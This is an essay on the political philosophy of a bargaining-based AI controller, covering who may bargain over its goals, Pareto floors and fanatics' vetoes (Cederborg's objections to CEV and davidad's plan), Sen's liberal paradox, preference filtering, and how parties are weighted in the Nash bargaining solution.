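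The criteria give different answers for a controller that runs one country's power grid and for one with worldwide effects.

| Who has a claim to a say | Controller for one power grid | Controller with worldwide effects |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone actually affected | Customers, grid workers, people who live near plants and lines, and neighbouring countries that trade power | Almost everyone |
| Everyone possibly affected | Almost everyone, because the choice of fuel affects the climate | Everyone, including future people |
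| Everyone coerced | Customers with no other supply, and power stations that must obey its instructions | Everyone on a broad reading; on a narrow one, mainly AI developers and chipmakers if its only task is to stop dangerous AI |
| Everyone, in proportion to stakes | Most influence for people who need electricity to stay alive | Roughly equal influence where survival is at stake, but more for local people on local matters |

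For the grid, nearly every criterion includes the customers, and the disagreement is mostly about outsiders. Miller suggests reducing it by separating the question of who decides from the questions of where the decisions apply and which issues the body may decide. Oxford City Council, for example, can decide about rubbish collection but not about health services. Similarly, if a neighbouring country fears that the grid controller will cut its electricity imports in a shortage, the designers could offer it a seat, or they could leave the list of parties unchanged and deny the controller any power over exports.

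A controller meant to end the period of acute risk from AI would have to operate wherever somebody could build a dangerous system, but its designers could still limit the issues it decides. A controller that only blocked dangerous training runs would directly coerce few people, whereas one that also distributed resources would shape everybody's life. On Miller's view, most of the world would have a much stronger claim to participate in decisions about the second controller. Brighouse and Fleurbaey go further and think that the number of issues with worldwide consequences already calls for some kind of world government.

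### A seat and the protection of the floor

Miller quotes Claudio López-Guerra's remark that a right to just treatment by a group is "quite different" from a right to take part in its decisions. The five-premise argument relies on this distinction because its first premise allows either participation or protection, though the two differ greatly in value.

| C's position | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
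| Baseline, without the controller | 60 | 30 | 10 |
| C has a seat | 80 | 50 | 30 |
| C has the floor but no seat | 90 | 60 | 10 |
| C has neither | 95 | 65 | 0 |

If C has a seat, the three groups share the surplus of 60 equally. If C has only the floor, the controller must leave it with 10 units, but the solver does not count C's gains, so A and B take 30 units each. If C has neither, A and B also divide its 10 units, for a total of 70. C needs no separate guarantee when it has a seat and the baseline is the disagreement point, because the Nash solution never gives a party less than its disagreement utility.

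If C is guaranteed its current resources but has no seat in the bargaining, it ends up with what it had before while total resources grow by 60%. Its share falls from 10% to about 6%. A's resources rise from six times C's to nine times, which may allow A to outbid C for land or dominate later negotiations.

The protection also depends on how well other people know what C values. A party with a seat states its own goals through the elicitors, but someone else has to specify what counts as a loss to a group without one. Suppose C has a fishing ground worth 8 of its 10 units, because its religion and family life depend on it. If A and B enter only the value of the fish, at 2 units, the controller can take the ground, give C 3 units and report that C has gained. The proof that it respected the floor would be correct for the values entered, but C would have dropped from 10 units to 5.

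A seat is more valuable in a bargain than in most votes. Miller notes that giving a minority the vote may not help it, since the majority can carry on as before. The Nash solution gives every party something whenever possible, so each new party takes a share of the surplus from the existing ones. In the running example, A and B each get 10 units less when C has a seat than when the bargain merely protects C. This gives them a strong reason to keep C out, and makes choosing the parties more contentious than choosing voters usually is.

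Protection may still be right for some stakeholders. Neighbours who trade a little power with the grid need assurance that the controller won't harm them, but might not want the work of bargaining over how it runs. Conitzer and colleagues mention small children and non-human animals, who cannot easily state preferences and might need dedicated representatives. But if a controller would reshape C's whole way of life, preserving C's previous level of resources does not answer its complaint that others are deciding how it will live.

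### Selection by power

Dahl, Abizadeh and Miller all ask who *ought* to have a say. In the 2022 plan, davidad hinted at a different approach when he wrote that a "founding coalition" might set the controller's time limit. He also hoped that the verification technology would be ready soon enough to make his strategy a "strong Pareto improvement for an implementation-adequate coalition". He defined neither coalition, but the second is presumably one with enough computing power, money, expertise and legal authority to build the system and prevent others from undermining it. If so, its members would have a say because they could build or block the controller.

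There is a good practical reason to include any government that can run its own superintelligence project. A bargain that leaves it out won't end the race, however fairly everyone else has agreed to it. An island state with no AI industry, by contrast, could stay outside without affecting the joint project's chances of success.

But a Pareto improvement for a coalition is a much weaker condition than one for everybody. If A and B can build the controller without C, the division that gives A 95, B 65 and C 0 is a Pareto improvement for their coalition. In his 2023 list, davidad called for a fair Pareto improvement for all citizens, which rules out that division. This change would protect C without including C in the bargaining.

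*Toward a Theory of Stakeholder Identification and Salience* (Mitchell, Agle and Wood, 1997) classifies a firm's stakeholders by power, legitimacy and urgency. A stakeholder has at least one of these attributes, so there are seven possible combinations. Selecting parties by power alone ignores legitimacy and urgency. Mitchell and colleagues wanted to explain which stakeholders managers notice, and managers have obvious reasons to notice the powerful. The list of parties who bargain over an AI controller's goals also needs a moral justification.

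If seats were given out by power alone, a chipmaker would get one because it can delay the project by withholding its products. A criminal group that has stolen an advanced AI model might also get one because it has power. It has an urgent demand but no legitimacy. The people of a low-lying island would be left out because they have no means of stopping the project. Yet their claim is legitimate and urgent, since the controller's decisions about energy could determine whether they keep their homes.

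Legitimacy is the hardest stakeholder attribute to define. *Thought Experiments for Conceptual Work* (Ajmani, Houtti and colleagues, 2026) examines a common definition in technology design: a stakeholder is anyone who uses a system or is affected by it. The paper imagines software that predicts whether a convicted defendant will reoffend. The owner of a for-profit prison earns more if the software overestimates the risk, so the definition makes the owner a stakeholder whose views designers should value. The paper also imagines that the people of Earth have elected an alien to make their laws, but the alien lives too far away for the software to affect it. The definition excludes the alien, even though voters gave it authority over the software.

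Ajmani and colleagues suggest asking instead whether the system has a moral or contractual obligation to the person, which they think excludes the prison owner and includes the alien legislator. The test gives sensible results here only because the obligations are fairly clear. For a worldwide controller, people would disagree about whom it owed anything beyond basic rights, so the test would restate the boundary problem without solving it. The legislator's claim also differs from an ordinary stakeholder's because it comes entirely from the voters the legislator represents. The prison owner raises a separate question, whether people can be excluded from the bargaining because of what they want.

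LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, treats an AI system as misaligned if it pursues one group's goals at the expense of another's, even if its goals are accurate and its behaviour is transparent. He uses the economists' term "principal" for a person on whose behalf an agent acts, and includes both the companies that own an AI system and the people it affects. His example is predictive policing, where the communities most affected have the least access to correcting the system. A formal proof that the controller carries out the bargain would not detect this failure, because the proof takes the list of parties as given.

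### The 2026 slowdown lawsuit

A dispute in 2026 showed how outsiders may react when powerful AI developers appear to coordinate. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in the development of advanced AI. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk had backed the call. The four led several of the companies that would have to agree to any slowdown.

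On September 18, subscribers to chatbots from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI sued the companies, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing down AI amounted to an unlawful agreement among competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, September). Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety, while Altman had said that safety work didn't need to wait for one. In November, most of the antitrust experts who answered a question for the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

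A founding coalition would have to make an agreement even if the leaders made none, and it would face the same objection. Competition law restricts deals between rivals partly because their customers are left out of the negotiations. A slowdown might benefit those customers by making a catastrophe less likely, but the companies cannot establish on their own that this benefit justifies what other people would lose.

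The subscribers are also an odd group to speak for everyone outside the companies, because their contracts give them a recognised relationship with the developers. Ajmani, Abdelkadir and Chancellor (2025), in *Secondary Stakeholders in AI*, interviewed 12 people whose connection to AI is less direct, including data workers and activists. The paper uses "secondary stakeholders" for people who influence AI systems but have no direct contract with them, such as Hollywood writers and Reddit moderators. Many such people have as much at stake in the pace of AI as a chatbot subscriber does, and some would want it slower, but a lawsuit by customers puts only the customers' interests before a court.

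A government waiver would be better than a private agreement because it would involve a public authority. But an American waiver, like ARIA's British mandate, would give people in other countries no say in a decision that affects them.

### Who chooses the choosers

Any proposal for choosing the parties faces the same objection, that somebody must have the right to adopt it. Suppose the groups in the running example vote on whether C should have a seat or only the floor. A and B each lose 10 units if C joins, so they vote against it, and C loses by two to one even if it can vote. A unanimity rule would let C block its exclusion, but would also let A block its admission. The result depends on the voting rule and on which decision takes effect if the groups fail to agree, and somebody has to choose both.

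The final stage of the 2022 plan has the regress problem. A weighted majority of stakeholders could replace the voting rule for approving a policy, but somebody would first have to choose the voters and their weights.

One answer is to start from existing states, which already have governments, courts and lists of citizens, so nobody has to create a new public. Sarah Song argues that theories based on affected interests or coercion pay too little attention to the conditions democracy needs. Miller says these include political equality and solidarity. Members of a stable group who decide many issues together can each expect to win some of the time, and are more willing to accept decisions that go against them. States often meet these conditions better than a group assembled for a single decision would.

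This reply works fairly well for a national power grid, because a parliament can authorise a regulator to choose the parties and can replace it if it chooses badly. For a worldwide controller, relying on existing states would carry over their exclusions. Stateless people would have no seat, and citizens of a dictatorship would have one in name only. Abizadeh would add that the borders themselves must be justified to the people on both sides. He allows that states might legitimately control their own borders, but only if a wider body that includes foreigners has delegated that power to them.

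Geography has also become a worse guide to whose interests are connected. *Proximity Principle, Adieu* (2024) argues that it made sense for neighbours to govern themselves together because they had the most frequent, certain and far-reaching dealings with one another. In an isolated country such as Japan before the American fleet arrived in 1853, those affected by the government, those subject to it and those living nearby were largely the same people. These groups no longer match when one state's decisions regularly affect people on other continents. A controller with worldwide effects would widen the difference further.

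Another reply is that no first body can be fully legitimate, so it should be able to correct itself. The founders would seat as many groups as they could, run the controller for a short period, and let excluded people challenge the list of groups before each renewal. The first list would still lack a democratic origin, but it would be temporary. Miller's objection to permanent contestation applies here, since a body whose membership is always in dispute may struggle to make consistent decisions. Fixed dates for revising the list would reduce that problem.

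Such a body needs to start out broad. *Proximity Principle, Adieu* gives the example of the British Reform Act of 1832. Before it passed, a radical newspaper assured its readers that people who gained the vote would help others to gain it, but many middle-class voters then resisted any further extension. The parties to a Nash bargain would have a similar incentive to resist new members, because every new seat reduces their share. A group that the founders include by mistake can at least argue against its removal, whereas a group they leave out has to rely on the goodwill of people who benefit from its absence.

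The remaining reply is to choose people by lot. Conitzer and colleagues point to research on how to select citizens' assemblies that represent a whole population. Such an assembly could bargain directly, or it could draw up the list of parties and then dissolve, so its members would gain nothing by keeping others out. A lottery also makes it hard for a company or government to pack the assembly with its supporters.

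A lottery can select only people who are in its pool. A random draw of 1,000 citizens of the richest countries would still exclude most of humanity. Small groups can also miss out by chance. In an assembly of 1,000 drawn from 8 billion people, a group of one million has only about a 12% chance of having a member. Organisers can reserve places for particular groups, but then they have to decide which groups qualify.

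The size of the pool is much less controversial when the controller affects the whole world, because almost every criterion gives some standing to everyone alive. The exception is a narrow reading of coercion, which applies only if the controller does very little. A lottery among all living adults would therefore need fewer disputed assumptions about membership than a lottery to govern one region's power grid, where people could reasonably disagree about whether to include a neighbouring country. But the global lottery would be far harder to organise, and powerful governments could refuse to build what the assembly asked for.

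## Parties who want others to be worse off

An assembly drawn from all living adults, or any list of parties long enough to represent humanity, might include someone who wants other people to suffer. A bargain with a status-quo floor handles such people badly because its rule against losses can forbid one party's gain if another party counts that gain as its own loss.

Thomas Cederborg raised this problem in April 2024 in a comment under davidad's *A list of core AI safety problems*, after making a similar argument in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* (2023). CEV, or coherent extrapolated volition, is Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that a superintelligence should do what people would agree on if they knew more and thought better. In the version Cederborg criticised, delegates representing every person negotiate as if a lottery would settle the final vote, so the alternative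 to agreement is a random dictator, a single delegate chosen by chance to decide the outcome.

### Fanatics in the lottery

Suppose a tiny group of fanatics regard everyone else as heretics who deserve punishment. If the lottery might pick a fanatic, and the winner may do anything, every heretic faces a small chance of the worst punishment a superintelligence could devise. The heretics' delegates would accept a guaranteed but milder punishment to remove that chance, and the fanatics would agree. The milder punishment could still be terrible, because it only has to be much less bad than the worst one. The fanatics sincerely want the worst punishment, so they are not bluffing.

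Yudkowsky accepted the objection in a 2023 note added to Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a wiki article on his proposal. In his example, 1% of people would create a hell for everyone else, and this hell is 100 times as bad as a good future is good. If the other 99% would each choose a good future for all, and getting nothing counts as zero, an ordinary person's expected utility from the lottery is

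$$0.99 \times 1 + 0.01 \times (-100) = -0.01$$

Ordinary people would therefore do slightly better by letting the fanatics take the entire future. The Nash solution would leave them above −0.01, but it would still measure their gains from that value.

davidad replied that his random dictator may choose only Pareto improvements over a world without superintelligence, which rules out punishing heretics. Cederborg agreed that this was an important difference. He then argued that the restriction would leave the dictator with nothing to choose from.

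### Gregg and Jeff

Cederborg imagines two people, Gregg and Jeff, who are both deeply committed to punishing heretics. They define heresy differently, so everyone alive, including the two of them, is a heretic to at least one of them. The argument then runs:

1. The floor allows a policy only if no party is worse off, by that party's own standards, than in a world without superintelligence.
2. Gregg and Jeff are both parties.
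3. Each of them is worse off by his own standards whenever a heretic's life improves, and no compensation would make up for it.
4. Everyone is a heretic to Gregg or to Jeff.

Therefore, any policy that improves anybody's life makes Gregg or Jeff worse off, and the floor forbids it. The floor also forbids punishing heretics, because that would make them worse off.

Cederborg adds that Gregg would find it intolerable for an AI to exist if it neglected its duty to punish heretics. In this version, even without Jeff, a single heretic who objects to punishment is enough to ensure that any controller makes someone worse off, either the heretic by punishing her or Gregg by sparing her.

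The argument assumes that preferences about other people count in the bargain, that some people will accept no compensation for others' gains, and that everyone has a veto. The second assumption is the most demanding. If hostile parties would accept compensation, Pareto improvements may still exist, although those parties would get a larger share.

In the running example, where three groups divide a surplus of 60 units, suppose that A dislikes each unit C gains as much as it values a unit of its own. Write $g_A$, $g_B$ and $g_C$ for the units each group gains. A's gain in utility is $g_A - g_C$, so the Nash solution maximises

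$$(g_A - g_C) \times g_B \times g_C$$

The best division gives A 30 units, B 20 and C 10, so the groups end with 90, 50 and 20 instead of 80, 50 and 30. Each unit given to C now uses two units of the surplus, because A needs another unit to offset its annoyance. C bears the whole loss from A's hostility, and the result is the same with the random dictator as the disagreement point.

Mutual hostility makes the problem worse. Suppose that A and C each mind the other's gain twice as much as they value an equal gain of their own. Each then accepts a division only if it gains at least twice as much as the other. Both conditions hold only if neither gains anything, so every Pareto improvement gives all the new resources to B. Even limited hatred can therefore prevent a pair of enemies from gaining anything. In Cederborg's case, nobody is in B's position, because Gregg and Jeff between them resent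 everyone.

Enemies can sometimes compromise if they share another goal. *Gains from Trade through Compromise* describes two value systems that are opposed on one dimension but agree on a second. The side that cares more about the second dimension accepts a loss on the first to compensate the other side. For example, A might tolerate C's gains as part of a deal that also prevents a pandemic, though Gregg and Jeff would refuse any such deal.

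It is hard to say whether people like Gregg and Jeff exist. In laboratory experiments, some participants destroy other people's money with no material gain to themselves, so some people do have hostile preferences. But someone who enjoys harming a stranger may still accept payment to stop, and people whose religions condemn one another trade every day. Cederborg replies that a population of billions needs to contain only two people who would refuse. A floor that gives everyone a veto is therefore very fragile, even if almost everyone is willing to compromise.

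Since davidad's list does not require a strict Pareto improvement, he could go ahead even if none existed. But someone would then have to decide whose objections to override. In the thread, davidad does not reply to this part of the argument.

### Bob and Dave

Trying to remedy this by leaving the fanatics out, or by counting only a group small enough to agree, risks counting too few people. Cederborg illustrates the danger with another pair. Bob wants heretics to suffer and thinks that half of all people are heretics. Dave is an altruist who wants people's lives to be as good as possible. If only Bob and Dave are parties, the Pareto improvements make non-heretics' lives much better and heretics' lives much worse. Bob insists on the punishment, and Dave accepts it because the average life improves.

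For instance, suppose everyone's quality of life would be 10 without superintelligence, and the controller can raise it to 30 for the non-heretics, who are half the population. Dave is satisfied as long as the average stays above 10, so the heretics can fall almost to −10. If everyone's quality of life without superintelligence would be only 2, the heretics can fall almost to −26. A worse baseline therefore lets Bob demand a harsher punishment. Dave has little power to resist because he cares about everyone, and Bob can offer him large gains for the non-heretics.

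This is a good argument against a floor that covers only the parties. A floor can also protect people who aren't parties to the bargain, and one that covered the heretics would block the deal. davidad's list also requires plans not to violate "the natural boundaries of humans", which would presumably rule out torture no matter who had agreed to it.

But if the floor covers everyone and protects them from everything they regard as a loss, the problem of Gregg and Jeff returns. To protect the heretics without giving the fanatics a veto, the designers have to decide that being punished counts as a loss and that seeing someone else go unpunished does not. Most people would agree with that distinction, but the Pareto principle does not make it.

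### Sen's liberal paradox

The economist Amartya Sen found a related conflict half a century earlier. *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (Sen, 1970) proves that no rule for turning individual preferences into a choice for society can satisfy two modest conditions for every possible set of preferences. The Pareto principle requires that if everyone prefers one option to another, society does too. Minimal liberty requires that at least two people each have the final say over at least one pair of options, such as whether they themselves read a certain book.

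The book in his example is *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, and the two people are Prude and Lewd. Econlib, an economics website, sets out their preferences:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
| Lewd | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |

Prude has the right to decide whether he reads the book and would rather not, so "nobody" beats "Prude". Lewd has the same right and would rather read it than have nobody read it, so "Lewd" beats "nobody". Both prefer "Prude" to "Lewd", so by the Pareto principle "Prude" beats "Lewd". Every option loses to another, so society has no best choice.

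Sen's theorem uses the Pareto principle as a reason to make a change that everybody wants, whereas davidad's floor uses it to give anybody who would lose from a change a reason to stop it. The theorem therefore does not prove that Pareto improvements are impossible. In both cases, however, the problem comes from preferences about how other people live.

The outcome in the book example also depends on the baseline. If nobody reads the book in the baseline, Prude objects to both alternatives and the floor blocks any change. If Lewd reads it in the baseline, the only Pareto improvement is for Prude to read it instead, so the bargaining solver would choose that, although Prude would rather neither of them read it.

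The philosopher Allan Gibbard replied to Sen in 1974 that people can give up their rights by agreement. On this view, Prude's liberty survives if he freely promises to read the book so that Lewd won't. This reply is good for two neighbours who sign a contract, but weaker for the Open Agency Architecture, in which people supply their goals beforehand and a program works out what they would trade. Prude might not consider giving up this right until he reads the report on the finished policy, and a majority could still approve the policy over his objection.

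davidad's list would also let stakeholders keep different models of the world, which might seem to leave more room for agreement. According to the science website Mapping Ignorance, the philosopher Hun Chung tested a similar hope by letting people describe and understand the same events differently. He proved that individual rights can still conflict with the Pareto principle.

### Filtering out preferences about others

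The economist John Harsanyi thought that utilitarians should exclude antisocial preferences, such as sadism, envy and malice, when calculating the common good. He argued that utilitarianism rests on goodwill towards other people, which does not require helping one person hurt another. Robert Goodin called this kind of filtering "laundering preferences" and contrasted it with rights, which leave people's preferences as they are but forbid some of the results. In a discussion of Harsanyi's work, the economist Yew-Kwang Ng defends a broader filter. He would ignore both kind and malicious concern for others where it makes people's preferences diverge from their own welfare.

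In the running example, filtering out A's hostility restores the division of 80, 50 and 30. But the designers would have to apply the filter to the bargaining as well as to the floor. If Gregg's utility in the bargaining still includes his hatred, the disagreement point lets him veto every bargain that helps a heretic, even after the designers have removed his veto from the floor.

A filter that keeps only people's preferences about themselves is simple, but it removes far too much. It would discard Dave's altruism, parents' hopes for their children and campaigners' concern for animals. It would also discard much of the list of prohibitions in davidad's plan, since a wish that nobody should become more likely to die is mostly a wish about other people.

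A filter that removes only hostile preferences is more attractive, but someone must decide which preferences are hostile. Wanting a murderer in prison is not usually malice, even if the murderer would be happier free. A community that wants a polluting factory to close may know that the owner will suffer, and may even be glad of it. Designers who judge preferences by motive need to know why people hold them, while those who judge by effect could exclude the preferences of anyone with a grievance.

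Under the Arbital article's proposal for who would judge, the AI first works out what humanity as a whole would want. It then predicts whether the people who contributed to the project, weighted by their contribution, would accept the result. If not, it repeats the calculation without the parts of people's decision-making that would act without concern for others if given unchecked power. The article argues that people who would override everyone else cannot complain when others override them. This is a fair answer to Gregg, but it lets the project's builders and funders decide when to leave those parts out, and they too may have interests at stake.

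Gregg could also rephrase his objection as a preference about himself, by saying that he does not want to be someone who has agreed to tolerate an unethical AI. A filter that excludes malicious preferences would miss this one, and a filter broad enough to exclude it could also exclude a pacifist's refusal to live under an AI that uses force.

### Measuring well-being impersonally

davidad's list says that a Pareto improvement should be fair to citizens "both by their own lights and from a depersonalized well-being perspective". As written, the impersonal test is an addition to each person's own judgement, so Gregg and Jeff keep their vetoes. It helps only if it replaces that judgement, at least for the floor. The controller would then have to preserve things like health, income and freedom from violence, and Gregg's disapproval would not in itself count as a loss.

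Gregg's distress might still count under an impersonal measure of well-being, if that measure includes how people feel. He would then lose something when a heretic prospers and he lies awake in anger. But good health or better housing could outweigh this loss, even if he would refuse the exchange, so we can no longer assume that no compensation is enough.

Sen's later work gives another reason not to rely entirely on people's own valuations. IEA's *Amartya Sen as Paternalist*, a post from a free-market think tank, describes his idea of adaptive preferences, which is that people with few options may lower their expectations and come to accept their lot. A woman in an oppressive household might report that she needs no income of her own, and a floor based on her report would protect very little. As the post's title suggests, critics see a risk of paternalism in this reasoning, because experts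 could use it to discount anyone's reported contentment.

The designers of the index would need a theory of what makes a life go well, and the economists or officials who chose the index's components would be making a moral judgement for everyone. Groups whose values aren't in the index are most at risk. A monastery, for example, may regard wealth as a danger. Citizens could choose the index by public deliberation, but it might still leave out what minorities cared about most.

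### Replacing the veto with a threshold

The designers could instead allow a policy if it leaves, say, 99% of people no worse off. Gregg and Jeff could no longer block it, and nobody would have to examine their motives. But 1% of the world's population is about 80 million people, so the controller could take everything a nation of that size owns and still meet the requirement.

A stricter threshold reduces this danger but doesn't remove it. If a policy may harm only one person in a million, it could still harm about 8,000 people, more than the population of many indigenous communities. The number of objectors a policy can override must be larger than the number of fanatics but smaller than the smallest group that deserves protection. No threshold meets both conditions if the fanatics outnumber that group.

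A threshold counts objections regardless of their content, so someone who objects because the controller would flood her village counts the same as Gregg. Whoever sets the threshold also decides how many people the controller may harm, and small minorities are most at risk. A threshold would be much safer if it applied only to disapproval of other people's gains, while a strict floor still protected each person's own life and livelihood. But the designers would then still need a filter to separate these two kinds of loss.

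### A say over preferences about oneself

Cederborg's own remedy is to give each person influence over which preferences about them the AI adopts. In his 2023 post, he suggested that the AI count a preference about a person only if it shows concern for that person's well-being or if that person would approve of counting it. Gregg's wish to see Jeff punished would then have no effect unless Jeff agreed. In his comments to davidad, Cederborg argued that this kind of influence would solve both the problem with Gregg and Jeff and the one with Bob and Dave.

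His follow-up, *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* (2025), gives a less violent example, in which another Dave likes to crack his knuckles. Everyone else wants the AI to change him into someone who doesn't, and they agree about everything else. An AI that does what the group wants would change Dave, but an AI that gives him real influence over preferences about himself would leave him alone. Cederborg concludes that no AI can do both. He considers this influence necessary for safety but not sufficient, and accepts that there will be many borderline cases.

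The remedy resembles Sen's condition of liberty, because each person gets special authority over matters that concern them. It also allows for Gibbard's reply, since Prude can approve of Lewd's preferences about him in exchange for a promise that Lewd won't read the book. The remedy adds the moral judgement that people's authority over their own lives outweighs what everyone else wants, even when the others are unanimous. This principle is attractive in the case of knuckle-cracking, and most liberal societies already accept some version of it.

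The exception for well-being is less secure. An inquisitor who sincerely believes that punishment will save a heretic's soul would describe his wish to punish as concern for the heretic. Cederborg says that any common-sense reading of the terms would solve the problem, but people who disagree about religion also disagree about what is good for someone. Requiring the affected person's approval would exclude the inquisitor, but it would also exclude a family that wants help for a relative whose addiction makes him refuse it.

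The designers must also decide which preferences are "about" a person. A woman who wants protection from a violent former husband has a preference about both her own safety and where he may go. If his approval were necessary, he could have her request ignored. Similarly, if A has taken land from C, C's wish to recover it concerns both C's livelihood and A's property. If that wish were classed as a preference about A, A could have it ignored.

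## How individuals, groups and nations are counted and weighted

After the designers settle who may bargain and which preferences count, they still have to decide how many parties there are. The Nash solution gives equal gains to parties in identical positions, but it does not define a party. In the running example, A, B and C start with 60, 30 and 10 units, share a surplus of 60 equally and end with 80, 50 and 30. But A could be an alliance of companies, and B and C could be two provinces of one country. If each company counted as a party, or the two provinces counted as one, the same formula would divide the surplus differently.

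### Merging and splitting

Suppose B and C bargain as one party. The two parties then gain 30 units each, so B and C end with 70 between them instead of 80. If B and C stay separate but A enters as three companies holding 20 units each, the five parties gain 12 units each, and A's companies end with 96 between them.

| How the groups enter | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| As three parties | 80 | 50 | 30 |
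| B and C as one party, sharing their gain equally | 90 | 45 | 25 |
| A as three companies | 96 | 42 | 22 |

The people and their resources are the same in every row. Using davidad's random dictator as the disagreement point wouldn't help, because the dictator would be one of A's companies three times out of five.

The outcome for B and C is an example of the joint-bargaining paradox, described by the economist John Harsanyi in 1977, in which a person does worse by bargaining as a member of a group than by bargaining alone. In *Bargaining and membership*, Gómez-Rúa and Vidal-Puga cite the economists Suchan Chae and Paul Heidhues, who explain that a group bargaining as one party trades several "rights to talk" for a single one, which benefits everyone outside the group.

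Chae and Heidhues's *Nash bargaining solution with coalitions and the joint bargaining paradox* treats a group as an institutional player whose preferences combine those of its members. They find that forming a group is unprofitable in pure bargaining, where nobody gains anything unless everyone agrees. Bergantiños, Casas-Méndez and colleagues (2007) proved that several other rules for bargaining between groups coincide with Chae and Heidhues's solution, so this paradox arises under those rules too.

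Workers who form a union usually gain from it, but their situation is different because an employer can hire some workers without the others. In *Bargaining Power of a Coalition in Parallel Bargaining*, Chae and Heidhues show a similar exception in television, where two cable operators in separate markets can get better terms from broadcasters by merging. *Hanging Together or Being Hung Separately*, a working paper on groups of governments that must agree unanimously, finds that an outsider who is unsure what the members would accept demands less from them as a group, although the talks may fail more often. Small countries might therefore benefit from negotiating as a bloc with an AI developer before anyone builds the controller, and then entering the bargaining solver separately.

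A group may also break up if its members are free to leave. If A's three companies bargain as a bloc, they gain 20 units, or 6.7 each. A company that leaves becomes one of four parties and gains 15, while the two that remain get 7.5 each. Either of them can then raise its gain to 12 by leaving too. Gómez-Rúa and Vidal-Puga study such decisions under a standard division rule called the Owen value, which gives the same figures in this example. They prove that if members switch one at a time, whenever switching benefits them immediately, the process always settles, which here happens once the bloc has dissolved.

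### The weighted Nash solution

One remedy is to give more influence to parties with more members. A *bargaining weight* $w_i$ is an exponent on party $i$'s gain, and the weighted Nash solution maximises

$$(u_1 - d_1)^{w_1} \times (u_2 - d_2)^{w_2} \times \cdots \times (u_n - d_n)^{w_n}$$

In the running example, where utilities are linear and the surplus can go to anyone without loss, each party's share of the surplus equals its share of the total weight. At the best division, moving a tiny amount from one party to another leaves the product unchanged, which happens only when every party has the same ratio of weight to gain.

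Suppose that A has 10 million people, B has 30 million and C has 60 million. With these populations as weights, the groups gain 6, 18 and 36 units and end with 66, 48 and 46. Each group then gains 0.6 units per million people. If the three groups have equal weights instead, each member of A gains six times as much as each member of C.

Giving a party extra weight has the same effect as counting it as several parties. Kalai (1977), in *Nonsymmetric Nash solutions and replications of 2-person bargaining*, proved that the weighted solutions for two parties are exactly those that come from applying the ordinary solution to copies of the parties. Similarly, A gains 36 units as three companies and would gain the same as a single party with three times the weight of B or C.

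*Bargaining among Groups* (Chae and Moulin, 2004) derives a family of solutions from a consistency condition and a few other requirements. In each solution, the bargaining power of a group with $c$ members is proportional to $c^\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is a constant of zero or more. Groups have equal power when $\alpha$ is 0 and power proportional to their population when $\alpha$ is 1.

The choice of $\alpha$ determines whether groups gain by splitting. With $\alpha = 1$, three companies that each have a third of A's people also each have a third of A's weight, so splitting leaves the total weight unchanged. With a smaller $\alpha$, groups gain by splitting, and with a larger one they gain by merging. *The Harsanyi paradox and the "right to talk" in bargaining among coalitions* (Vidal-Puga, 2012) derives population weights by letting people keep their own right to make proposals when they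 join a group. The paradox then disappears for convex games, in which a new member adds at least as much to a large coalition as to a smaller one within it.

Groups weighted by population still have a reason to inflate their membership. A company might count its customers as members, or a church might count everyone it has ever baptised.

### What the weights could reflect

The main ways of weighting the parties give very different results. The table assumes that C has twice as much at stake as either A or B, and that A supplies 70% of the chips, money and engineers, B 20% and C 10%. It also assumes that A and B can build the controller together without C.

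| Basis for the weights | Weights of A, B and C | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One per party | 1, 1, 1 | 80 | 50 | 30 |
| Population | 10, 30, 60 | 66 | 48 | 46 |
| Stake | 1, 1, 2 | 75 | 45 | 40 |
| Contribution | 7, 2, 1 | 102 | 42 | 16 |
| Power to build or block | 1, 1, 0 | 90 | 60 | 10 |

Giving each party the same weight is simple and suits parties that matter as communities, such as a people with its own language. But it lets a group gain influence by splitting into several parties, and it makes a person's influence depend on the size of their group. Weighting parties by population treats individuals equally but leaves a small community with almost no influence over the result.

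Brighouse and Fleurbaey recommend weighting votes by stake. Doing the same here would favour people whose lives depend most on the controller's decisions, but again every group would have a reason to exaggerate its stake.

Weighting by contribution makes A more likely to provide its chips, because it gets a larger share in return. It can also seem fair to reward the people who make the surplus possible. But a group's ability to contribute usually depends on how much it already owns, and contributions are hard to measure. The people whose writing helped train the AI models have also contributed, and there is no agreed way to compare their contribution with a supply of chips.

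Weights based on power would make the bargain more stable, because the strongest parties would have little reason to walk away. However, the ability to wreck an agreement does not entitle anyone to a larger share of it. In the table, C has a weight of zero, so it gets the same outcome as it would if the floor protected it but it had no seat.

The designers could treat power as a limit on the bargain instead of a weight. Ray and Vohra (2025) model the alternatives that groups of parties have to a general agreement as constraints on the Nash bargaining solution. For example, suppose A and B could produce a surplus of 50 without C. They would reject any division that gave them less than 50 together, and the best division that satisfies them gives A and B 25 units each and C 10. C ends with 20 units in total, compared with 30 under equal weights and 10 when power sets the weights.

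### Why the bargain cannot set its own weights

*The Coarse Nash Bargaining Solutions* (Nakada and Nakamura, 2025) shows that efficiency, independence from units, continuity and consistent choice lead to a weighted Nash solution, but these conditions do not determine who deserves more weight. Adding anonymity, the condition that swapping the parties' names makes no difference, forces the weights to be equal. But anonymity is a form of symmetry, so a large country could reasonably reject it.

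The parties could try to bargain over the weights first. In the running example, each group's weight determines its share of the surplus, so this preliminary bargain is over the same 60 units as the main one. Its solution would be whatever weights the groups entered it with, whether equal, based on population or anything else.

Voting on which weights to use has the same problem. A and B both do better under equal weights than under population weights, so equal weights win if each group has one vote. Population weights win if each person has one vote, because C's 60 million people outvote the other 40 million.

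Another approach is to ask what weights people would choose if they did not know which group they belonged to. Their choice depends on whether people or groups are the basic unit, which has to be decided first. If they imagine that they could be any person, they have a 60% chance of being in C and good reason to want population weights, whereas if they imagine that they could be any group, with equal chances, they have more reason to want equal weights.

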